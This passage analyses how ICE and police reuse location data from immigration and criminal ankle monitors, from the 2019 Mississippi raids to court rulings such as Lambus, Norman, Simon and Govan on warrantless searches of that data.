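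### The immigration programme

There is much better evidence of reuse in immigration enforcement. ICE first tried out its Intensive Supervision Appearance Program (ISAP) in 2004 (Daly, 2026, *ICE steps up surveillance of immigrants with increased electronic monitoring*). The program is run by BI Incorporated, a subsidiary of GEO Group, which also operates private detention centres. ISAP is the main part of what ICE calls Alternatives to Detention. Pinto and Wolf, of the American Immigration Council, describe the purpose as letting people stay in their communities while their deportation cases proceed.

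BI supervises people through ankle monitors, a GPS wristwatch called VeriWatch or the SmartLINK app. On a personal phone, SmartLINK confirms the user's face and location only at check-ins, so a person who checks in weekly may leave one recorded position a week, while an ankle monitor stores a trail for the whole week. BI-issued phones can also track people continuously, and a privacy expert told Coda Story that ICE's failure to discuss this in its privacy assessment "seems like a gaping hole".

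### The Mississippi raids

On 7 August 2019, ICE agents searched seven chicken-processing plants in Mississippi and detained about 680 people. The court soon unsealed the sworn statements used to obtain the search warrants. The Associated Press reported that, according to those statements, data from monitoring bracelets indicated that people without permission to work were at all seven plants.

*GPS tracking of immigrants in ICE raids troubles advocates* (Silva, 2019) quotes the documents in more detail. ICE told the court that queries of people in Alternatives to Detention had shown 21 undocumented immigrants working at Peco Foods plants, 14 of them at the plant in Canton. One was a Guatemalan woman authorities had first encountered at the border in 2016. Agents ran "queries of historical GPS coordinates" from her monitor and found that she went to the Canton plant several times a week and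 stayed about ten hours. ICE listed another 21 people who worked or had worked at the Koch Foods plant in Morton.

The quoted passages don't make clear whether agents searched for every monitor inside the plants, as in crime-scene matching, or started with people they already suspected. Besides the location trails, ICE had informants in the plants and signs of forged documents, and some people on monitors had told the agency where they worked. The filings therefore confirm that location data supported the warrants, but not that ICE needed it to get them.

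The data affected many people who were not on monitors. Food Safety News' *Federal court orders property seized in immigration raid returned to Koch Foods* (2020) reports 342 arrests at Morton, so at least 321 of those arrested were not among the 21 people on ICE's list. A year after the raids, ICE's *Managers, supervisors, human resource personnel indicted* (2020) announced indictments against four people, including managers, for offences that included harbouring immigrants and helping them obtain false Social Security cards.

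Koch Foods sued over the search. It argued that ICE had treated ankle monitors as a "scarlet letter" proving that the wearer could not legally work, when many courts order monitors for other reasons. This objection applies whenever ICE relies only on seeing a monitor, but it is weaker for the Guatemalan woman whom ICE described in the warrant, because ICE also stated that she had no work authorisation. Judge Carlton Reeves ordered the government to return the original documents, which Koch needed to run its business, but let the government keep copies. The order did not settle whether ICE could use the location data.

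An ICE spokesman defended the practice by saying that people released on electronic monitoring "are, in fact, subject to electronic monitoring". Matthew Albence, then the agency's acting director, said workplace cases involved complex criminal investigations of employers and employees. Judy Rabinovitz of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that ICE was tracking people for reasons unrelated to whether they would appear in court. Michelle Lapointe, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, asked whether ICE had told people about such uses before they agreed to wear a monitor. The spokesman's answer addresses neither point, because a person can know that a device is tracking them without knowing that investigators will use the location data against their employer and co-workers.

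### More ankle monitors, and arrests at check-ins

After the raids, ICE moved most people to the SmartLINK app. ICE had 43,233 people on GPS devices in August 2019, but TRAC counted only about 4,000 ankle monitors in June 2023. That number rose to 17,796 by March 2024, so the return to ankle monitors began before Donald Trump's second term. SmartLINK still covered 84 percent of participants in mid-2025, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of ankle monitors ignites surveillance, privacy concerns*.

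The increase continued in 2026. In September, *ICE ankle monitor use jumped 76% in one year* (Shakur, 2026) reported that rise. Lawyers in the San Francisco area told Daly that ICE was using the devices more often and keeping people on them longer. One 21-year-old woman with no criminal record had worn hers for almost two years. Focal News' *Ankle Monitor Surge in Chicago Leaves Asylum-Seeker in Constant Fear* (2026) reported that ICE's Chicago office had issued nearly 3,800 monitors that year, 40 percent more than in 2024. Since the whole programme had shrunk by about half from its 2022 peak, ICE was collecting fuller records on a smaller group of people.

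The programme has also led directly to arrests. In June 2025 NBC News reported that ICE had arrested more than 2,200 people in one day, including hundreds enrolled in Alternatives to Detention. Lawyers said that ICE had texted clients to call them to early check-ins and had detained them when they arrived. For someone with a final deportation order, such an arrest is close to the programme's purpose. It is a much greater change for someone with an open case who has kept every appointment, because attending check-ins was how that person avoided detention.

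These arrests relied on the duty to report, not on stored location data. A monitor can help officers find someone they have decided to detain, but the Mississippi filings remain the clearest public evidence that ICE searched records of past movements for another purpose.

The Trump administration defends ankle monitors as a cost-effective way to make people comply, and they cost far less than detention. But *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) describes a shift from a low-cost app to devices that bring GEO significant revenue, so the saving is doubtful for people whom ICE would otherwise have supervised by phone. Amica Center, which gives immigrants legal help, says that GPS monitoring causes anxiety and depression and makes it hard to keep a job. Its evidence comes from its clients and includes no comparison with similar people on the app.

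### What ICE's privacy rules allow

ICE's *Tech and Privacy Questions* states that BI keeps SmartLINK data in its own encrypted database and shares them only with ICE. The data belong to the federal government, and the contract forbids BI to sell or disclose them. These terms do not limit how ICE uses the data.

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, published a privacy assessment of the programme in March 2023, almost twenty years after the programme began. ICE presented the assessment as proof of its commitment to privacy and transparency. Wiener (2023) called it deficient, already outdated and probably wrong about key facts in *New ICE Privacy Impact Assessment Shows All the Ways the Agency Fails*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and campaign group. According to Coda Story, officials acknowledged in the assessment that monitoring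 data could end up in the department's other databases. They described this risk as "partially mitigated" by a policy requiring data sharing within the department to follow the law.

Such rules would not have prevented what happened in Mississippi. According to ICE (2019), its criminal investigators carried out the searches there, and its deportation officers, whose division runs the monitoring programme, made the detentions. Both groups work for ICE, so the location data could pass from one to the other without BI disclosing anything to an outsider.

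## Courts test the reuse of monitoring data, 2012 to 2020

The judge in the Koch Foods case did not decide whether ICE could use location data from ankle monitors against an employer. Criminal courts were already ruling on similar reuse, because defendants whose monitors had placed them at a crime asked judges to exclude the data. These courts came to consider whether the authorities had acted lawfully when they fitted the monitor, and whether the police carried out a second search, needing its own justification, when they later looked at the data.

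### From a car to an ankle

The two questions go back to *United States v. Jones* (2012). Officers investigating drug trafficking secretly attached a GPS device to the defendant's vehicle and tracked it for four weeks. They had a warrant but violated its terms when installing the device, so the courts treated the tracking as warrantless. Weinstein (2017) explains in *United States v. Lambus*, a federal trial court ruling from New York, that the Supreme Court justices found a search for different reasons. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the Court relied on the physical act of attaching a device to private property to obtain information. Five justices wrote or joined separate opinions stating that long-term GPS monitoring intrudes on reasonable expectations of privacy in most investigations. Four of them thought the tracking had become a search before the four weeks ended.

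Scalia's reason applies to attaching the device, and the other reason applies to what the government then learns from it. The distinction mattered little in *Jones* because the same investigation installed the device and used the data. With an ankle monitor, a probation officer usually fits the device, and a detective may look at the data months later for a different purpose.

In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the Supreme Court extended Scalia's reasoning to devices on the body, in this case the GPS monitors that North Carolina required repeat sex offenders to wear. It sent the case back to the state courts to decide whether such a search was reasonable.

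North Carolina's highest court ruled for Torrey Grady in August 2019. It held that the state could not automatically impose lifetime monitoring on people for being classed as "recidivists" once they had finished their sentences and were no longer on probation, parole or other supervision. The state had produced no evidence that its programme prevented sex offences. The ruling did not end monitoring for people still under supervision or cover every other category of offender in the statute. It limited the collection of location data, so it protected people like Grady from later police searches of that data only by preventing the state from recording it.

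For people still on probation or parole, courts relied on *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987). Probation officers had searched a man's home without a warrant after a detective told them there were or might be guns there. The Supreme Court upheld the search, reasoning that supervising probationers is a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement, that probation officers must be able to act quickly, and that probationers can expect less privacy than other people. The hard question in the monitoring cases was how far this reasoning extended to the police, who don't supervise probationers or parolees.

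### Parole monitors in criminal investigations

Sometimes the officer supervising a monitored person also investigated crimes. *No Expectation of Privacy in Ankle Monitor GPS Data* (Wallentine, 2017) describes *United States v. Mathews*, a federal case in Colorado. Mathews was wearing a GPS ankle monitor on supervised release, and his parole officer also belonged to a task force investigating two pawnshop robberies. The officer checked the monitor's records, which showed Mathews in the shops at the time of the robberies. Mathews argued that the officer had acted as an investigator, and that any other investigator would have needed a warrant.

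The judge agreed that the authorities were searching Mathews for as long as he wore the monitor, but found that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the data. His release conditions already let a parole officer search his person, vehicle and home, and checking the records intruded on him less than that. It therefore didn't matter which officer had looked at them. The judge also noted that the data were historical rather than live, but that point became much weaker a year later, when the Supreme Court protected a phone customer's past location records in *Carpenter*.

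In *United States v. Lambus*, police used the monitoring data for much longer. Kamel Lambus left a New York prison on parole in March 2012. Thomas Scanlon, an investigator in the parole department, suspected him of dealing drugs after seeing photographs of him with large amounts of cash. In May 2013 Lambus missed a curfew, and his parole officers fitted him with a GPS monitor without consulting Scanlon or any federal agency. Lambus signed a form accepting monitoring until his supervision ended, but he said a supervisor had threatened to send him back to prison if he refused. The supervisor told the court he had probably said the need for the monitor would be reviewed in three to six months.

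Within weeks Scanlon asked Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, for help. He e-mailed its agents maps and charts of Lambus's movements dozens of times over nearly two years. When a federal prosecutor told the investigators in December 2013 that they needed evidence of more drugs, Scanlon asked the parole department to keep the monitor on. He also asked Lambus's parole officer not to start proceedings over minor violations, which might have exposed the investigation. In one e-mail he remarked that Lambus constantly ignored his curfew, which the monitor had been fitted to enforce. By the time federal agents arrested Lambus in July 2015, he had worn the monitor for 791 days, according to Techdirt's *Court Says 791 Days Of Warrantless Location Tracking 'Unreasonable'* (2017).

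In December 2016, Judge Jack Weinstein found the tracking unreasonable but refused to exclude the data from evidence. He thought the officers had acted in good faith because earlier appeals court rulings allowed parole officers and police to work together, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit's Lambus Decision Analyzes the Admissibility of Wiretap and GPS Evidence*. He changed his mind in May 2017, after more hearings.

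This time Weinstein treated using the monitor as a separate search from installing it. He reasoned that once federal agents took the lead, the parole officers had stopped meaningfully supervising Lambus and were passing evidence to investigators. He relied on *United States v. Birrell* (1972), in which city police had lawfully taken papers during a murder investigation. The appeals court in that case held that federal investigators still needed their own warrant to search the papers for evidence of perjury.

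Weinstein also noted that the agents had obtained a warrant to track Lambus's phone when they suspected he had tampered with the ankle monitor. He took this as evidence that they knew they needed one. A federal tracking warrant lasts at most 45 days unless a judge extends it, so a judge would have had to review the monitoring repeatedly. Weinstein excluded the location data, but not evidence the agents could have found independently, such as by watching Lambus in the street.

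The government appealed and won in July 2018. In Kearse's account of the facts in *United States v. Lambus*, the parole department played a much larger role. Federal agents had no direct access to the data, gave Scanlon no instructions and never recommended that he continue the monitoring. Scanlon's job also included identifying the rest of the drug ring, because other members might be on parole. According to Justia's *United States v. Lambus* (2018), the appeals court held that the monitoring was reasonably related to the parole officers' duties. It added that Lambus could not reasonably expect privacy, because he had chosen the monitor over a possible return to prison and knew it would run day and night until his supervision ended.

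The two courts disagreed about whether investigators could change the purpose of a monitor after parole officers had fitted it. Weinstein looked at how the data were used over two years, whereas the appeals court found a connection to parole throughout. The appeals court's approach would rarely restrict what the data are used for, because almost any crime by a parolee also breaches parole. That approach is harder to apply to people awaiting trial, because the state is not trying to reform them.

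### Police search everyone on monitors in Washington

Investigators already suspected Mathews and Lambus, but police in Washington, D.C., had no suspect until crime-scene matching led them to Zackary Jackson. Glickman (2019) gives the facts in the opinion for the city's highest court in *United States v. Jackson*. Jackson was on probation for attempted robbery, had missed five appointments, and had been arrested again in Virginia. In January 2015 a Washington detective asked the city's probation agency to put Jackson on GPS because he might be committing robberies. The agency found that Jackson met its own criteria for monitoring and fitted him with a device for at least 30 days.

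Less than three weeks later, two men robbed a couple at gunpoint shortly after 1:36 a.m. The probation agency had given the police direct access to its database. A detective entered the location and a time window of 1:20 to 1:45 a.m., and the system returned Jackson and one other person. The victims said the robbers' car had waited in an alley and then come back down the street, and both trails matched this account. Police followed Jackson's trail to an apartment building, arriving before 3 a.m. They found the car there and one victim's bank card near the stairs.

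The trial judge excluded the evidence. She accepted that Jackson could not expect privacy from the probation agency, which had told him it would track and store all his movements. But neither his monitoring contract nor his probation conditions mentioned the police, and officers had searched the data without suspecting anyone in particular.

Glickman reversed her decision. He first held that fitting the monitor was a lawful special-needs search, because Jackson's conduct on probation justified closer supervision. He then concluded that Jackson could not reasonably expect the agency to keep the data from the police. The agency's website described its work with the police to match monitors to crimes, and in 2006 it had published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, about sharing GPS data.

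That notice was necessary because the federal Privacy Act restricts disclosures by federal agencies, including this one. The act permits "routine use" of a record without the person's consent if the use is compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. This requirement is a form of purpose limitation in American law, but it did not help Jackson, because Glickman thought it clear that catching probationers who commit crimes was compatible with supervising them. As in *Lambus*, the court defined the original purpose broadly enough to include the police investigation.

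Jackson probably didn't know any of this, since few people on probation read the Federal Register. Glickman pointed out that when Jackson learned of the monitor, he had complained that he "wouldn't be able to do anything". Jackson may have expected the police to see the data, but he could equally have been complaining about an officer following his movements. Jackson also cited *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that tested patients for drugs and gave the results to the police. Glickman replied that hospital patients, unlike probationers, have ordinary expectations of privacy.

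The opinion is strongest on how little the detective looked at. He learned nothing about anyone who was not at the scene, and he tracked Jackson only for the minutes after the robbery. But he could query the database directly, so this restraint was his own choice. Glickman approved only the search that had taken place and declined to say whether the police could explore the data more widely.

### A hunch after probation had ended

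A Massachusetts case involved a search that began with a person instead of a crime. In April 2012 Jamie Johnson admitted violating his probation and asked for a GPS monitor to avoid jail. He wore it for six months, and then his probation ended. In September 2013 police arrested him near a break-in in another town and suggested that a Marshfield detective check his old location records against unsolved burglaries. The Plymouth County District Attorney's Office charged him with breaking into ten homes in three towns while wearing the monitor. A single match might have been a coincidence, but it is hard to explain innocently why he was near ten homes around the times they were burgled.

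In *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, Kafker (2019), writing for the majority of the state's highest court, explicitly separated the fitting of the monitor from the later review of its data. Fitting the monitor was a search, but a reasonable one given Johnson's record. The review required its own analysis because police had conducted it for an investigation after his probation ended. Kafker concluded that the review was not a search. He reasoned that Johnson knew he was wearing the device because he had offended on probation, and could not reasonably expect his presence at a crime to remain private. He added that the government's interest in crimes committed during probation continued after the probation ended.

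A Massachusetts statute lets police inspect probation records "at all times". Kafker said the statute supported his conclusion but could not settle the constitutional question. The legislature had enacted it in 1880 and last amended it in 1938, long before probation records could contain a location for every minute. He also limited the ruling to checks aimed at the times and places of particular crimes. The case might be different if police mapped all of a probationer's movements or browsed through months of data.

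Justice Barbara Lenk dissented. She accepted that fitting the monitor was lawful and that the state could keep the records indefinitely. But she would have required a warrant before the police searched them, because Johnson had finished his sentence and was no longer on probation. She wrote that the police had only a hunch that he was responsible. She objected that under the majority's rule probation never fully ends for anyone who has worn a GPS device, since police could examine the records decades later, even if the person had never offended again.

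Lenk compared the case with *Carpenter*, where the Supreme Court had said that tracking a phone was like attaching an ankle monitor to its user. The police would have needed a warrant for Johnson's phone records, and she saw no reason to give less protection to data from an actual ankle monitor. She also doubted that the search had been narrow. One family had been away for four days when someone burgled their home, so the police had probably checked Johnson's location for all 96 hours. Her own court had allowed police to examine only six hours of phone location data without a warrant.

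The justices also disagreed about what evidence they could consider. In a separate case, a probation employee had testified that she searched Johnson's movements minute by minute for the whole time he wore a later monitor. Lenk thought she had probably used the same method in this case. Kafker would not consider the testimony because the judge who ruled on the data had not heard it, and Johnson's motion described checks at certain times on certain days. A rule that allows only targeted searches can be hard to enforce, because the defendant has to prove how widely the police looked and they may have kept no record.

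### Norman and the purposes of bail

Both majorities relied on the reduced privacy of convicted people, but Eric Norman was still awaiting trial. In July 2015 a Boston court released him on charges of possessing drugs with intent to distribute and motor vehicle violations, and ordered him to stay out of Boston and wear a GPS monitor. The following month two men robbed a home in Medford, outside the city. Police had no suspect, so they asked the probation service whether anyone on a monitor had been there. The service identified Norman and found that he had also visited an address in Everett before and after the robbery. Officers got a warrant to search that address and found more evidence. A victim shown his photograph was "almost positive" that he was one of the robbers.

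In *Commonwealth v. Norman*, decided in March 2020, the state's highest court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the location data and the evidence it led to. The judge had relied on the limits of Norman's consent, but the high court held that requiring him to wear the monitor was unlawful, so prosecutors could not use what it had recorded.

The prosecution argued that Norman had consented by signing a form stating that the data were not private and that officials might share them with law enforcement. The court replied that his signature was the only evidence of consent, and that he would presumably have gone to jail if he had not signed.

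Imposing the monitor without consent required a legitimate purpose. Massachusetts judges have no general power to invent conditions of pretrial release, so the court looked for purposes in the bail statute.

| Possible purpose | Did the statute allow it for Norman? | Did the monitor serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting him back to court | Yes | The court saw no evidence that it would |
| Protecting witnesses and the court process | Yes | Probably not, as the drug case seemed to have no victims or civilian witnesses |
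| Protecting a victim or the community in a domestic-abuse case | No, because he faced no such charge | Not relevant |
| Deterring crime in general | No | Not relevant |

Prosecutors relied mainly on the last purpose. They argued that a passage in the statute letting judges restrict a defendant's associations or conduct also allowed conditions to prevent crime. The court disagreed because the legislature had dealt with dangerous defendants in other provisions, which have their own requirements and would have been unnecessary if the ordinary bail statute already covered dangerousness. One of these provisions allows prosecutors to ask for detention or conditions in certain felony cases involving force.

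The ban on entering Boston did not justify the monitor either. A GPS device can enforce such a ban, but keeping Norman out of the city did not help ensure that he would return to court there. Nobody could determine the judge's intent, because the record contained no reasons and the audio recording of the hearing no longer existed.

The court also described the burden of wearing a monitor. On an average day, 34 percent of people on monitors in the state set off an alert, often because of a weak signal or low battery. They might have to leave work to find a signal, and an unresolved alert could lead to an arrest warrant. Since Norman's monitor served no permitted purpose, the court had nothing to weigh against this burden.

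Norman won because of limits that the legislature had placed on bail. The court did not hold that police need a warrant to search a lawful monitor's data, or that data collected for one purpose can be used only for that purpose. A legislature could weaken the protection by adding crime prevention to the purposes of bail, although the court cautioned that even a monitor with a valid purpose must be worth the intrusion. The ruling also did not help defendants whose monitors served a permitted purpose, such as keeping them away from a victim. Anthony Govan was in that situation, and Gaziano answered the remaining question in Govan's case in 2025.

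### What a signature proves

Almost everyone on an electronic monitor has signed some form of agreement. Kate Weisburd, the law professor who criticised the consent forms for recording devices, published *Sentenced to Surveillance* in 2020. UNC School of Government's *Warrantless Review of Electronic Monitoring Data* cites it for questioning courts' increasing reliance on consent to uphold warrantless searches of location data. People may sign because they are threatened with jail, and they may not know that the police will have access to the data.

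Some judges had accepted an agreement of this kind. In a separate case, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, Meade (2017) rejected Johnson's appeal about a monitor he had agreed to wear while awaiting trial. The trial judge had reasoned that anyone wearing a GPS device knows it tracks their movements, and so cannot expect them to be private. The Norman ruling undermines the consent part of that argument. Weinstein had also found that Lambus's signature was not voluntary, and that at most he had agreed to a few months of monitoring.

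Other courts avoided the issue. In *Lambus*, the appeals court said the real question was whether Lambus had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and Glickman took the same approach in Jackson's case. Both men's signatures still counted against them as evidence that they knew about the tracking. Glickman also thought Jackson had a real alternative. He could have refused the monitor, in which case the agency would have asked a judge to change or revoke his probation, or he could have worn it and asked a judge to end the monitoring. The chance to go before a judge answers some of the criticism of how agencies impose monitors, but it is less useful against a police search that the person doesn't know about.

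Replacing consent with notice would also let the government remove privacy protection by announcing that it is watching. Lenk and Weinstein both quoted Justice John Paul Stevens, who had asked whether officials could end the privacy of the home by declaring on national television that they would enter without warrants. Kafker replied that notice was relevant but not decisive, and that the test remained what society would consider reasonable.

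The outcomes differed because Jackson was a convicted probationer whose monitor the court considered justified, while Norman was awaiting trial on a monitor that served none of the purposes of bail. The wording of their forms doesn't explain the results. The court let police use Jackson's data although his contract did not mention them, and Norman's data was excluded even though his form named law enforcement.

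## Warrantless sharing upheld and then put in doubt, 2021 to 2026

The Massachusetts statute that supported police access to Jamie Johnson's location data dated from 1880. In 2022 New Mexico passed a law that dealt with GPS data directly, House Bill 68, which covers people on pretrial release. According to the UNC School of Government, police there can get the data without a warrant if they have reasonable suspicion that it will be useful as evidence. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts rather than a hunch, but it is a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. Police can ask for immediate access only to investigate a serious violent crime, serve an arrest warrant or respond to a credible threat to the public. The state's supreme court then issued an order that requires an officer only to fill out a one-page form.

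New Mexico's lawmakers made this decision openly, so "function creep" in Koops's sense doesn't describe it well. The form also records what the officer asked for. Such a record would have helped in Johnson's case, where the justices disagreed about how much data the police had looked at. But no judge checks the officer's reasons beforehand, and the standard is awkward to apply to crime-scene matching. A detective who knows only where and when a crime happened usually has no particular reason to think that someone on a monitor was there. A strict reading of the law would rule out most such searches, while a loose one would allow a search after any serious violent crime.

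### A daily copy for the Raleigh police

Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, got much more data with less paperwork. Spiegel, in *Can Law Enforcement Review Ankle Monitor Location Data Without a Warrant?*, describes the arrangement behind *State v. Thomas*, which the state's court of appeals decided in September 2024. A private company ran the monitors for the state's probation and parole department. At the end of each day, the Raleigh police could get a "data dump" covering everyone on a monitor. Ten officers could also log in to look up individuals.

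After a fatal drive-by shooting, an informant told police that Thomas had been involved, and they learned that he had been wearing an ankle monitor that night. One of the ten officers looked up his monitor data without a warrant. It showed Thomas travelling towards the scene before the shooting, near it at the time and moving away afterwards.

Thomas was on post-release supervision, which follows a prison sentence. He argued that only his supervising officer could review the data, because a state statute named that officer as the person who could search his body, vehicle and home without a warrant. The court answered that this provision covered only physical searches. The provision on electronic monitoring refers to a device that lets "the supervising agency" monitor people on probation, but states only that people on post-release supervision may "be monitored electronically". The court concluded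 that the second wording did not exclude the police. It also found that someone in Thomas's position could not reasonably expect privacy in the data, so the police officer who reviewed it had not conducted a search.

The ruling rests too much on a few words, which the legislature may have chosen without thinking about the police. It also leaves open whether police need a warrant for the data of someone on probation. The same court had heard a probationer's case in *State v. Gallion* (2022), but his lawyers had not properly raised the Fourth Amendment issue. The officers in that case got a warrant soon after hearing about the location data by phone, so getting one was feasible. North Carolina's appeals courts had not ruled on people awaiting trial either, and Spiegel advised officers to get a warrant for both groups.

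Thomas's appeal was about the look-up, but the daily transfer matters more for limiting reuse. Once the police have their own copy of everyone's movements, they do not need a probation officer to approve a request, and they still have that copy if the company later deletes its records. The police in Thomas's case started with a suspect, but Spiegel's impression, which he calls anecdotal, is that officers more often start with the place, and that many routinely begin a case by running a crime-scene match.

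A Pennsylvania appeals court also ruled on the issue in 2024, reasoning in *Commonwealth v. Rosendary* that the defendant was "on notice" that the parole system received his location around the clock to make sure he did nothing prohibited. As in *Lambus*, the court described the purpose of parole monitoring broadly enough to include detecting new crimes. Gaziano later cited *Rosendary* in Govan's case, although Govan was awaiting trial and not on parole.

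### San Francisco's sharing rule

San Francisco's sheriff runs the city's pretrial monitoring. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described how the programme worked at first in *Simon v. City and County of San Francisco* (2025). After a judge ordered monitoring, the defendant went to the office of a contractor, Sentinel, to have the device fitted. According to the complaint, defendants first learned of the sheriff's own rules at that office, without a lawyer present, and went back to jail if they did not sign them.

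One rule let any law enforcement officer search people on monitors, and their cars, belongings and homes, without a warrant whenever the officer chose. Another let the sheriff share their location data with "other criminal justice partners". Other agencies could get the data from the sheriff on request, without a warrant or any stated suspicion. The ACLU of Northern California, which represented the people who sued, says the sheriff routinely shared both live and stored locations. Police could use this data to follow one person or to run a "virtual sweep" for everyone on a monitor near a crime.

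Three criminal defendants filed the lawsuit in September 2022, asking the court to end both rules and to make the sheriff delete people's location data when their cases closed. In May 2023, while the lawsuit was under way, the sheriff's office and the city's criminal court changed the procedure. Judges began to read a warning aloud at the release hearing, with the defendant's lawyer present. They told the defendant that the sheriff would continuously track and record his or her movements and keep the data, and that law enforcement agencies could receive it for criminal investigations until the case was over. The judge then asked whether the defendant understood, had been able to consult a lawyer and agreed.

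In February 2024 Judge Jon Tigar granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. He divided the people on monitors into an "original rules" subclass, who enrolled before the change, and a "revised rules" subclass, who enrolled after it. He barred the sheriff from sharing either group's location data but declined to order any deletion. He thought the sheriff had taken over a judge's job by setting conditions of release. Because the sheriff applied the same conditions to everyone, judges could not decide whether a particular defendant needed them.

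In April 2025, the appeals court left the ban on sharing in place for the original subclass, because judges had made no record of ordering the sharing. By then the ban protected at most four people in that subclass. The court lifted the ban for the revised subclass, which included nearly everyone.

Judge Jay Bybee, who wrote the majority opinion, assumed that tracking people and sharing their locations was a search, because GPS tracks a person more closely than the phone records in *Carpenter* did and the sheriff had not seriously disputed the point. He then had to decide whether the search was reasonable without a warrant. In *United States v. Scott* (2006), the same appeals court had held that a signed form did not by itself justify warrantless searches of a man awaiting trial. The judge in that case had checked off conditions on a standard list without finding that the man was more likely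 than anyone else to commit a crime.

Bybee thought San Francisco's hearings provided what *Scott* had lacked. The lead plaintiff, Joshua Simon, was accused of strangling his ex-girlfriend. The transcript of his August 2023 hearing ran to more than twelve pages, and the judge heard both sides before ordering monitoring and reading the warning. Bybee reasoned that a finding of this kind, together with agreement in a lawyer's presence, greatly reduced a defendant's expectation of privacy. The Ninth Circuit counted consent in the sheriff's favour even though the defendants' alternative was jail, a circumstance in which the Massachusetts court in Norman's case had given a signature almost no weight.

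Bybee weighed this against the government's interest in solving crimes quickly. The plaintiffs pointed out that San Francisco judges usually issue warrants within five to ten minutes. Bybee answered that immediate sharing still helped, including in nearby cities that people on monitors could visit. This is a fair point when a suspect is on the move, and the sheriff's examples were of "fast-moving events". It is much less convincing for stored data. A detective who wants to know who was on a certain street last week can wait ten minutes, but the ruling allows both kinds of sharing.

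The plaintiffs also weakened their case by bringing a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole instead of its use against one person. Under Supreme Court precedent, they had to show that the rule would not be valid in any circumstances. Two transcripts of careful hearings were therefore enough to defeat the challenge, despite other transcripts in which the plaintiffs said judges had given no individual reasons. A defendant whose own judge gave no reasons could still object in a later case.

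Bybee also rejected the argument that the sheriff had taken over the judges' role. He described the programme as an offer that a judge was free to refuse, though he acknowledged that some judges disliked the sheriff's conditions and felt they had no alternative. Judge Salvador Mendoza dissented on this point, calling the arrangement "conditions-on-conditions" and quoting a judge who had told a defendant that it was "not the Court that's imposing" the search condition. He also objected that the court's form told defendants to obey "all orders and rules" from the sheriff's staff, which he thought gave the staff unlimited authority. But Mendoza declined to discuss the Fourth Amendment, so no judge on the panel concluded that sharing the data was an unreasonable search.

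A side dispute produced some evidence about who needed a monitor. In September 2024 Tigar ordered the sheriff not to require the search condition when a judge considered it unnecessary. The sheriff then stopped new enrolments, saying that a less restrictive programme would endanger officers and the public. The plaintiffs submitted evidence that the jail population fell after that. It should have risen if monitors had mainly been keeping people out of jail. Other things may have lowered the population, but the evidence fits the earlier signs of net-widening in the city. The appeals court still suspended Tigar's order.

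The appeals court refused the plaintiffs' request to rehear the case. Its earlier ruling concerned only the temporary ban, so it sent the lawsuit back to Tigar.

### Why the search for Govan was not a search

Six weeks after the San Francisco ruling, the highest court in Massachusetts decided Anthony Govan's case. Gaziano first had to decide whether the state could put a monitor on him at all, the issue on which Norman had won. Prosecutors had accused Govan of threatening to shoot his ex-wife's family and to kill her if she testified. She had not given prosecutors her address, so nobody could program an exclusion zone around her home. Both sides assumed that without a zone, only Govan's consent could justify the monitor.

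Gaziano disagreed, because the judge had also told Govan to stay away from his ex-wife and her daughter wherever they were. The monitor could not sound an alarm when he approached them, since nobody was tracking their locations. But if his ex-wife reported that he was following her, officials could check his trail, and knowing this might deter him. Gaziano considered this enough to make the monitor reasonable, and did not rule on consent. In October 2025 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Benjamin Tariri vs. Commonwealth* (2025) applied the same test to a disbarred lawyer accused of embezzling from clients. Officers had arrested him at Boston's airport as he tried to board a one-way flight to Iran. The court approved a monitor to stop him from fleeing, but police use of the data was not at issue.

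In Govan's case it was. Gaziano accepted that the detective's review needed its own constitutional analysis because a different official did it for a different purpose. He wrote that the detective acted on a "hunch" that someone on a monitor might be responsible for a shooting unrelated to Govan's existing charges.

The detective had video of people in two parked cars exchanging gunfire at about half past one in the morning. The video did not identify the gunman from the black car, but showed that he was short. The detective asked the probation service who had been nearby between 1:20 and 1:40. He received five names, with the times each person entered and left an area several blocks wide, how close they came to the address, their highest and lowest speeds, and a map of their approximate positions.

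Govan's movements seemed to fit those of the black car, so the detective asked for more data. The probation service sent an hour of it, showing Govan's exact position, speed and direction each minute. The detective concluded that the data matched the gunman's route, then found video of a black Chevrolet arriving near Govan's home at about 1:45.

Gaziano gave two reasons why neither request was a search. The first was that Govan had notice. At an earlier hearing, the court had warned Govan that it could revoke his bail if he committed a crime while on release. Gaziano inferred that Govan must have understood that the authorities could check his location for signs of a new crime, and that the police would see that information. This is a generous reading, because the court had warned him about the consequences of a new crime, not the uses of GPS data. San Francisco's revised warning is far more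 specific. Gaziano also noted that the record contained no signed agreement on the terms of the monitoring.

His other reason was that the police had looked at so little data. Massachusetts courts protect privacy in the "whole" of a person's movements, and Gaziano compared the hour of data to watching someone make a single journey. In earlier cases, the court had let police obtain up to six hours of a person's phone location records without a warrant, and had found no search when cameras recorded a driver's number plate on the way to and from Cape Cod. Unlike a few weeks of data, twenty minutes or an hour would not reveal habits. He left open whether the police could make repeated requests, ask for longer periods or check several days.

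Gaziano measured the intrusion by what the police learned about Govan. He did not consider how many people's records the probation service had searched to find the five names, or what the other four might have expected.

Other courts had mostly reached the same result, but for different reasons. In *United States v. Hunt* (2021), a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed police to review an hour and a half of data from each of two days, reasoning that the periods were short and the defendant had implicitly consented. In *People v. Henderson* (2022), a New York court relied on an agreement that mentioned sharing with law enforcement. The Colorado court in *People v. Campbell* (2018) applied the third-party doctrine, as though someone on a monitor had voluntarily handed over his location data. These differences became important a year after Govan's case, when the Supreme Court reconsidered both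 short searches and the third-party doctrine.

### Chatrie and the Google location database

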